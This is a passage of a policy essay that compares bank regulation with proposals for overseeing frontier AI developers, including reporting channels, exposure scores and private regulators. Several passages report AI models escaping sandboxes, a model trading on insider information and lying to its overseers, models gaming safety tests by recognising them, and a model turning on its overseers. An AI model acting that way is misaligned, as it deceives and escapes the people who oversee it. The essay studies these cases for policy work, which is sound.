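In the reporting layer, "finders" send standard reports to a government coordinator. Finders include developers' own testers, outside contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators. They report four kinds of problem:

- capabilities that could help with hacking, weapons or mass persuasion
- signs that a model is escaping control, such as copying itself elsewhere
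- security breaches, such as the theft of a model
- hidden flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a planted backdoor

The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and sends each to a group of "defenders" who specialise in that danger. Each group agrees on its first steps in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, and sends the most serious cases to the National Security Council. Developers' engineers can serve in these groups but must step aside from reports about their own company. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI do the technical work.

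OpenAI could have used a channel like this in 2026, when the managers who dealt with the July crash did not know what another team had noticed in May. Under the plan, the second team could have alerted a loss-of-control group outside the company, though the team would still have had to recognise that the behaviour was worth reporting.

The coordinator would also track what developers have in common, including training data, cloud providers, test suppliers and staff who move between companies. It would raise an alert if, for example, the same jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) worked on two developers' models within a set period. Anthropic's four incidents in one supplier's exercises would have been a good reason to question the supplier's other customers. Mehta concedes that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure such links, and that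 comparable data for AI do not exist yet.

### Compute, red teams and robustness

A bank's buffer is money, but an AI developer's would consist of precautions, such as more testing, outside audits and tighter limits on what a model can reach. Three measures would determine how many precautions a model needs. The first estimates how much damage it could do:

Exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

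Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely used one.

The second measure counts the work of red teams, people who attack a model deliberately to find its weaknesses:

Weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the developer or can see little of the model. Full access to the model's internals scores 1, and ordinary outside access scores 0.2.

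The third is a robustness score, also from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools, under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta describes what the score should include but gives no exact formula.

The paper's worked example is Model X, a research agent used by about 400 of a developer's staff. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70 because it can use many tools and work for long periods but cannot release code by itself. Its reach score is 0.15, higher than staff use alone would justify, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems.

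Multiplying the three numbers gives an exposure of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only some of the model's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures, which raise the exposure to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier. A developer that discloses less therefore faces stricter treatment.

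This gives developers a reason to be open, but disclosing the tools might not be enough. If the disclosure confirmed that autonomy was exactly 0.70, exposure would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵ until the developer also narrowed the estimate of reach.

Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, most of which barely count:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
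| Outside contractor that can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute, with outside access and higher usage limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X scores 0.62 on robustness because it reliably refuses single hostile prompts but becomes less consistent on long tasks. It loses access to the software pipeline until an independent audit and can write only to approved parts of the network. The developer cannot give it new users or tools until outsiders have tested it further.

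Under these weights, developers gain by giving outside testers more access. If the developer gave the institute full access, the same 80 hours would count as 80 instead of 32. But the developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outsiders by having 20 of its own staff test the model for about a month (3,333 hours × 0.3). Mehta would discount hours spent repeating old tests, but a separate minimum for independent testing would be a simpler remedy.

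A more serious weakness of the exposure formula is that a model in a perfect sandbox has no reach, so its exposure is zero however capable it is. To prevent this, Mehta sets a small minimum for reach once a model passes a capability threshold. If that minimum were 0.01, Model X in a sandbox would still score only about 2.6 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the strictest tier's threshold. OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes too, and a regulator using this formula would have rated them nearly harmless just before they got out. A safer formula would score reach by what a model could affect if its containment failed.

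### Stricter rules during a surge

Mehta also proposes a "capability surge index", which would do for AI what the credit-to-GDP gap does for bank lending. It combines how fast total exposure is rising across the most important developers, whether models have crossed preset danger thresholds, and how fast scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten requirements for everyone. It could depart from the index if it gave reasons. Requirements would ease when progress slowed, which might help them survive a change of government.

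The first ingredient could miss a surge. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's leader, so if all agents became twice as autonomous at once, no developer's score would change. Total exposure would then rise only with training compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. The index would therefore probably have to rely mainly on the test scores.

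Developers whose failure could harm the whole industry would be classed as "systemically important AI institutions", much as the largest banks are classed as G-SIBs. They would face stricter requirements across the company, regardless of how any one model scored. Developers would also need plans for safely shutting down a dangerous model, similar to the living wills of large banks. The paper sets no numerical cut-off for the tier, which would leave room for developers to dispute their designation, as MetLife did.

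The paper reports no experiments, and all its thresholds are illustrative. Mehta plans to test the system through exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, and to measure how quickly people sort the reports and respond. Those exercises could show whether the reporting layer works, but would provide much less evidence about whether a model with an exposure of 6 × 10²⁵ is twice as dangerous as one with 3 × 10²⁵.

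### Rules for companies or for models

Exposure scores depend on training compute, which other researchers consider a poor basis for deciding whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. A 2024 California bill that relied on training compute would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

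They would regulate companies instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general-purpose AI. They compare AI to banking rather than medicine because a lapse at a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because its maker gets careless. Some AI dangers, such as a saboteur on the staff or a stolen algorithm, do not come from a model's properties.

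A company might split itself up to stay under $1 billion, but banking law already deals with this by looking at who controls each firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* adds that a small firm's application could cause serious harm in a sensitive area such as critical infrastructure.

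The two approaches are fairly compatible. A regulator could use spending to decide which companies to watch, and measures like Mehta's to help decide which of their models to examine first.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills puts less faith in measures of any kind and proposes a version of bank supervision. The law would let companies train the most capable models only if they accepted supervisors, who could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first the supervisors would mostly learn and spread good practice. If they found serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

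Giving examiners access and discretion suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had similar access and discretion, and they chose to wait. Supervisors would probably act sooner if some findings automatically required them to respond, as a low robustness score does in Mehta's plan.

### Who would do the regulating?

In the United States, the idea with the most political support in 2026 was a private regulator modeled on FINRA, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, had also proposed one.

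*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a private regulator for AI might operate. Every frontier developer would have to join, and models would need to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the company. A government agency would approve the regulator's rules and could write its own if the regulator failed to act. The main advantage of a private regulator is expertise, because it could pay good AI engineers, who can cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

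Critics worry about leaving so much of the regulation to the industry. Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute essay *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepts a self-regulatory body only as part of AI regulation.

Lenny Mendonca and Martin Baily start from the banks that use AI. They see the same extreme concentration and hidden connections that preceded 2008, and cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses. Mendonca and Baily propose three remedies:

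- Regulators would identify the AI, cloud and chip companies on which finance depends.
- Those AI providers would have to show that they had backup systems and that customers could switch to a rival. Financial firms would face limits on relying on a single provider.
- Banks would run stress tests for events such as the failure of a major cloud company.

Backup suppliers would help a bank through an outage. They would help less with the mistakes that different companies' models share.

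Other proposals are broader and less specific. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for three international bodies in *The AI power paradox* (2023). According to GZERO Media, one would advise governments on the science and another would monitor an arms race. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would manage AI's disruptive effects. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) compares this kind of oversight to that of the Financial Stability Board, and says such financial bodies operate largely above normal politics. But the Financial Stability Board relies on consensus, which is possible because governments want roughly the same thing from banks. Governments would find it harder to agree on AI, which they also treat as a source of military power.

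*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) offers principles for writing AI rules rather than a new institution. Black swans are extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI laws deal mainly with immediate harms and neglect these larger ones. The paper's five principles are anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and "recalibrating risk". Kolt counts the 2008 recession as a black swan, although only the way the losses spread was truly unpredictable. Principles like diversification are most useful against that kind of surprise.

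### Gaming, capture and abuse

Mehta identifies seven ways the plan could fail. Three are side effects. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, so governments would need common minimum standards, as they have for banks. Strict rules might slow useful research or drive it underground, which is a reason to apply them only to the largest projects. Developers might also race to pass a milestone before the rules tightened, so requirements would rise gradually. The other four could undermine almost any version of bank-style regulation.

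The most likely problem is that developers would learn to score well without becoming safer. German banks reported lower risk estimates on loans when those estimates affected their capital requirements. In the worked example, a developer that persuaded the coordinator to cut the top estimate of autonomy from 0.85 to 0.66 would leave the strictest tier without changing the model. To counter this, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, which work like the Basel floor on banks' own models. Developers would publish their own score beside the standard one, and auditors could penalise them for misreporting.

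Those are sensible precautions, but auditors would have less evidence to check the scores against. Economists could show that the German estimates were too low because they knew how many borrowers later defaulted, but no comparable record would show that an autonomy score should have been 0.85. The robustness score would be even less reliable, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would earn a high one. INSEAD Knowledge warns that copying finance's "riskometers" could lead regulators to overlook important dangers, since there are no past AI crises to learn from. Examiners would do better to use the scores to decide where to look than to treat them as proof that a model is safe.

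Companies could also capture the regulator by hiring its staff or by knowing far more than it does. Mehta would require officials to wait before joining a developer and to disclose their private meetings. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the private regulator's board, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public seats and 10 industry seats. Thomas would also fund the regulator through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. The regulator would be less protected from the industry as a whole, because revenue from the charge would still rise and fall with the industry's spending.

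Governments might abuse the system too. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies, demand secret access to their models or punish those that criticised them. The worry is plausible in the United States. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, says the administration has regularly blocked releases without specifying its criteria. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas's proposal relies on the private regulator's board for independence because the president could not dismiss its members.

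Mehta would limit by law what officials can do with the reports, keep models and user data out of them, and let companies challenge decisions in court. MetLife's victory shows that judges can restrain a regulator that ignores its own guidance. Mehta would also make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. This is the weakest of these protections, because good rules could lapse as easily as bad ones.

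Finally, heavy rules could protect large developers from competition. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technology repeatedly frightens people into passing laws that "entrench incumbents". The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the $1 billion threshold would. Mehta also suggests grants and free compliance software.

For the companies that remain, testing would be cheap. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, 3,333 hours of testing would cost about $1.7 million, less than 0.2% of the spending threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. Delays would cost far more, and would hurt a company with one important model more than a company with several. Large developers could also gain by writing the rules, so Thomas would have the government decide who must join the private regulator.

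### What could start now

Much of this would be useful even before people agree on how dangerous AI is. Developers could report incidents and near misses in a common format, and tell a regulator which suppliers, training data and monitoring models they use. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly disclose major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. With regular disclosure, nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as new. They say gathering such evidence is arguably the main task of AI regulation for now, and Wills also favours building expertise before imposing rigid rules.

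Regulators could also calculate exposure and robustness scores for a few years without attaching penalties. The Basel Committee did something similar with the leverage ratio, which banks had to publish from 2015, three years before the minimum was due to take effect. A trial would show whether two evaluators gave the same model similar scores. If they didn't, there would be no point in basing requirements on the scores.

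Evidence-triggered regulation needs the same information, because the rules can't be triggered if nobody is measuring. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if rules apply only after a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with its old safety policy. Every large developer would therefore have to test and report from the start, whatever the results.

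Some of this could begin without a new law. Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust claims, and that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. Mehta would also start with a voluntary trial, and would build in the limits on government use of the data, because a later administration could take over the reporting system without redesigning it. But a company with something to hide could stay out of a voluntary system, so Congress would eventually have to make reporting compulsory. That would be a much smaller step than giving officials power to restrict models based on untested scores.

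## Where does the comparison between finance and AI break down?

Compulsory reporting would be useful for AI whether or not the comparison with finance holds, but most of the other proposals depend on it. Mehta, who relies on the comparison most heavily, lists four places where it fails: AI has no lender of last resort, no accounts to audit, and no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk, and its cycles are much faster. AI also has no past catastrophes to learn from, and a capable model might act against the people overseeing it. Other differences make AI easier to oversee than banking.

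### Nobody can lend the world out of an AI catastrophe

The bank with $3 of capital could have survived its run if a central bank had lent it the missing $12 against its loans, because it would not have had to sell those loans cheaply. Central banks can do this for a whole banking system at once because they create the money they lend.

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) records 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including a few borderline cases. Laeven and Valencia find heavy emergency lending in crises of every kind, with a median peak of 20% of banks' deposits and foreign debts. They also credit early intervention with stopping the American bank runs of March 2023 from spreading. Emergency lending in that episode peaked at only about 1% of US banks' liabilities.

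Emergency lending works best when a bank has sound loans and is only short of cash. The lending can't make bad loans good. In the median crisis in a high-income country, the shortfall in output from its earlier trend added up to 32% of a year's GDP over four years, although other shocks caused some of that. A central bank also can't create another country's currency. Lebanon's banks owed most of their deposits in dollars when their crisis began in 2019, and the IMF later estimated the financial system's losses at more than three times the country's yearly output.

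Some AI failures would resemble a shortage of cash. If a popular model stopped working for a day, for example, its users could switch to a backup. But no authority could recall an engineered virus released with a model's help, or easily remove an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against such a system: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight it. The first two would do enormous damage even if they worked.

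Governments would also have to find out who or what was responsible. This was a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The nearest substitute for a lender of last resort is preparation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Spare systems and stocks of medical supplies can limit many kinds of damage, but only if someone has paid for them beforehand.

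AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. This difference weakens the case for waiting more than any other, at least for irreversible catastrophes. It also makes monitoring more valuable, because warnings matter more when the damage can't be repaired, but they have to come early enough for someone to act on them.

### 164 crises and none

Even the count of 164 banking crises is not fully settled. The previous version of the database listed 151 between 1970 and 2017. Laeven and Valencia have since added 13, eight of which began between 2014 and 2016, so economists recognised those eight only years later.

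Estimates of how often crises happen also vary. The 2010 BIS speech *Basel III and Financial Stability* puts the average at one every 20 to 25 years in both industrial and emerging countries, or a 4% to 5% chance each year. The estimate of one year in 43 for a typical OECD country implies about half that chance. Regulators can tolerate this much uncertainty, since a rule that is clearly worthwhile when the annual chance of a crisis is 4% is often still worthwhile when it is 2%.

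There is no comparable base rate for AI catastrophes, and the absence of any so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to a mass audience in November 2022. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% in each of the four years since then, there would still have been a 66% chance of seeing none (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Four years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high risks, but the models in those years were weaker than the ones developers are building now.

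People who favour waiting can fairly say that nobody has shown the danger to be large. But if they wait for a record of past crises like the one in finance, the disaster they hope to prevent could happen first. The lack of a record is a much smaller problem for monitoring that looks for particular faults than for gauges like the credit-to-GDP gap. Counting how often agents escape from tests, for example, can show how often the early steps of a disaster happen, though not how often the later steps would follow.

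### Nothing to audit and no useful price

A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, and an auditor can check the entries. If a bank claims to have lent $100 to a company, the auditor can ask the company. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounting identity. What a model can do in a test depends on its tools, its instructions and how much the tester spends, so a later tester may get much more out of the same model. Alignment, or how well a model's aims match what people intend, is even harder to measure.

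Better access doesn't fully solve this. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about what it meant.

The lack of market prices matters less than Mehta suggests. Lenders should charge a risky bank more, but in early 2007 they hardly did. A price might be even less informative for an AI developer. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company's share price would be nearly the same whether a potential disaster would cost outsiders ten times the company's value or a thousand times.

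Mehta also anticipates the harsher criticism that the plan could give false assurance. Its scores are estimates built on other estimates, AI may move too fast for supervisors to use their judgement, and the agency that would run the plan currently has little wish to enforce anything. Officials could have ratios and tiers that look rigorous but lack the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta replies that the plan borrows the function of bank rules rather than their form, and that the scores are a starting point for exercises that could prove them wrong.

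The reply is reasonable for a trial, but in finance, people later came to treat careful estimates as facts, as they did with AAA ratings and the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Regulators could guard against this by deciding in advance what would discredit a score. For instance, they should stop using the exposure score if models with high scores have no more near misses than models with low ones. They could also add precautions for models with bad scores without removing any for models with good ones.

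The measurement problem therefore weakens monitoring that depends on scores. It is at least as much of a problem for waiting to apply rules until there is evidence of risk, since that depends on measurement too. Simpler facts, such as which developers share a supplier or how many agents have escaped, are no harder to collect than a bank's loan records.

### Months instead of years

American household debt and house prices showed signs of danger for five years before the 2008 crisis. AI moves much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

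Silicon Valley Bank's examiners spent seven months on an agreement that they never delivered. At the current pace, AI models' time horizons would roughly quadruple in that time. American regulators were still finishing their version of Basel III in late 2026, 16 years after the Basel Committee published it.

The speed of AI progress weakens the case for waiting, because a government that starts drafting a rule after a warning may finish it several generations of models too late. This is true even though a model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon, and slow adoption may delay some of the harm.

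It also makes yearly reports and periodic inspections less effective for monitoring. Mehta would measure trends over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. That is probably the right approach, but it requires tests that can keep up with AI capabilities, which Kinniment and colleagues report are also getting harder to measure.

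The speed of AI may also weaken the financial system's own defences. Danielsson and Uthemann expect panics that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours when AI systems manage banks' money. They recommend emergency loans that start automatically when market indicators reach preset levels, since officials might not have time to meet.

### When the thing under supervision resists

Mortgage securities could not try to deceive anyone, but bankers sometimes did, as Lehman's Repo 105 deals showed. Supervisors deter such deception by threatening people with fines, dismissal or prison. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that such rewards and punishments don't work on AI systems. A regulator can still punish the company, but the company then has to control a system that may not respond as an employee would.

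In a 2024 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model received private information, traded on it, and then lied to its overseers.

Mehta describes a more dangerous version, in which a model behaves well while it gains abilities and influence, then turns on its overseers once their control weakens. Mehta expects robustness tests to reveal such a model before release, but if the model recognised the test, it could earn the same score as a safe one.

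One of the main disagreements about AI risk is how much weight to give the possibility that a model will deliberately conceal what it does. Models have behaved deceptively in experiments, but Anthropic found no sign that its agents in the 2026 incidents had tried to hide their actions. If deliberate concealment is a realistic danger, it badly weakens the case for waiting for more evidence, since the model could withhold that evidence. It also weakens monitoring that relies on a model's answers or written reasoning. Records the model can't alter, such as network traffic and use of computing power, would be more reliable.

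### What is easier to oversee about AI

Before 2008, thousands of American banks and mortgage companies made home loans. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could place inspectors in all of them. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. Membership is voluntary, and the forum has neither legal authority nor government oversight, but it shows that most of these companies can already be brought together. Having so few companies to oversee is an advantage that will shrink if smaller developers catch up. It also creates a risk, because one flaw can affect many customers when there are few suppliers.

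Computing power is easier to trace than most financial risk. AIG's credit default swaps existed only as contracts, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments could track shipments and keep inventories of those chips, which would help them find large unreported projects. Tracking would be less useful for finding smuggled chips or small models that perform unexpectedly well, and it couldn't show what a model was for.

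Regulators can't put a bank through repeated panics to see when it fails, but they can run copies of an AI model through a thousand versions of the same situation. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that financial regulators connect their own AI systems to those of banks and ask the banks' systems how they would react to a shock. Regulators could then find out in advance whether many of the systems would sell at once. The answers would be useful only if the systems behaved the same way in a real panic.

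Closing Lehman set off losses around the world, but a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and if only its researchers use the model, the main harm is lost work. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks depended on would be much more like closing Lehman, so Mehta's shutdown plans are meant to reveal such dependence beforehand. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can switch off every copy.

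Finally, bad news about a bank can make its problems worse by starting a run, which is why the Treasury's promise of capital mattered so much in 2009. Announcing a problem with an AI model doesn't usually make the problem worse, unless the announcement tells attackers how to exploit it. Disclosure can also help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from METR's readers. Both risks are much smaller if companies report confidentially to a regulator that can keep the reports secure.

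These advantages considerably strengthen the case for monitoring. They could also make waiting safer, because a government that knows where the leading models are and can have them switched off has less need to restrict them early. But this is true only if the monitoring is already in place.

### When is a rule worth its cost?

Bank regulators can estimate roughly what a rule is worth. *An assessment of the long-term economic impact*, the Basel Committee's 2010 study of its planned reforms, compares the output saved by making crises less likely with the output lost because loans cost more. If the chance of a crisis is 4.5% a year and the median loss is 32% of a year's GDP, the expected loss is about 1.4% of GDP a year. A rule that halved the expected loss would be worth about 0.7% of GDP a year, or nearly 0.4% if crises came only once every 43 years.

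Gulf News' *The price of crisis prevention* makes a similar calculation for the world. If a crisis every 50 years cost a year of world output, people should be willing to pay up to 2% of output a year to prevent it. That assumes the payment prevents every crisis. If it prevented half of them, the limit would be 1%.

The same reasoning applies to AI, but with made-up numbers. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and averts half the expected harm from some AI failure that has a 2% chance of happening. If the failure would cost $40 billion, the expected harm is $0.8 billion, and the rule averts $0.4 billion of it. That is less than the rule costs, so waiting is better. If the failure would cost $1,000 billion, the rule averts $10 billion, and acting is clearly better. In general, acting early is worthwhile if:

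Chance of failure × loss × share of harm the rule averts > cost of the rule

The answer also changes with the chance of failure, which no record supplies. This table shows the expected harm that the $1 billion rule would avert:

| Chance of failure | Loss of $40 billion | Loss of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2% | $0.4 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $50 billion |

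If a failure would cost $40 billion, the rule pays for itself only if the chance of failure is above 5%. If it would cost $1,000 billion, any chance above 0.2% is enough. Informed people's estimates for AI differ by much more than these figures do, so they can accept the same calculation and still reach opposite conclusions.

The size of the loss also affects how much a society can learn by waiting. It can recover from a $40 billion failure and write a better rule afterwards, as governments did after much larger financial losses, but it could not use the lessons of a loss nobody could recover from.

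Still, a rule isn't justified just because someone can imagine a large enough loss. If the loss were $1 million billion, a 0.0002% chance of it would be enough to justify the $1 billion rule. But with chances that small, nobody could tell whether the rule reduced the danger or slightly increased it, for example by moving development to less careful companies.

How well an early rule would work is almost as uncertain as the chance of failure. If the rule averted 5% of the harm instead of half, it would only just break even at a 2% chance of losing $1,000 billion. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain. In early 2025, RAND researchers questioned 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic that most of these were feasible or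 desirable, and they became more sceptical as the rounds went on. This is only indirect evidence about effectiveness, because a measure can be politically difficult and still work well, but it is a reason not to assume that a hurried rule would avert half the harm.

A government that waits can also act before the failure if it gets a warning. Suppose the rule it adopts then works just as well as one adopted early. In the $1,000 billion case, acting early is worth $10 billion if no warning would come in time. If a usable warning would come in time in 90% of cases, acting early adds only $1 billion, about what the rule costs. At 95%, waiting is better. A usable warning is one that officials notice, believe and act on before the damage is done. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners noticed and believed the warnings but didn't act on them in time.

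If regulators wait for evidence before acting on irreversible dangers, they therefore need monitoring that almost never fails, and nobody has yet built that for AI. Monitoring itself is much easier to justify. Even a 2% chance of losing $40 billion is an expected loss of $800 million, so a reporting rule that cost $20 million would pay for itself if it averted 2.5% of that loss.
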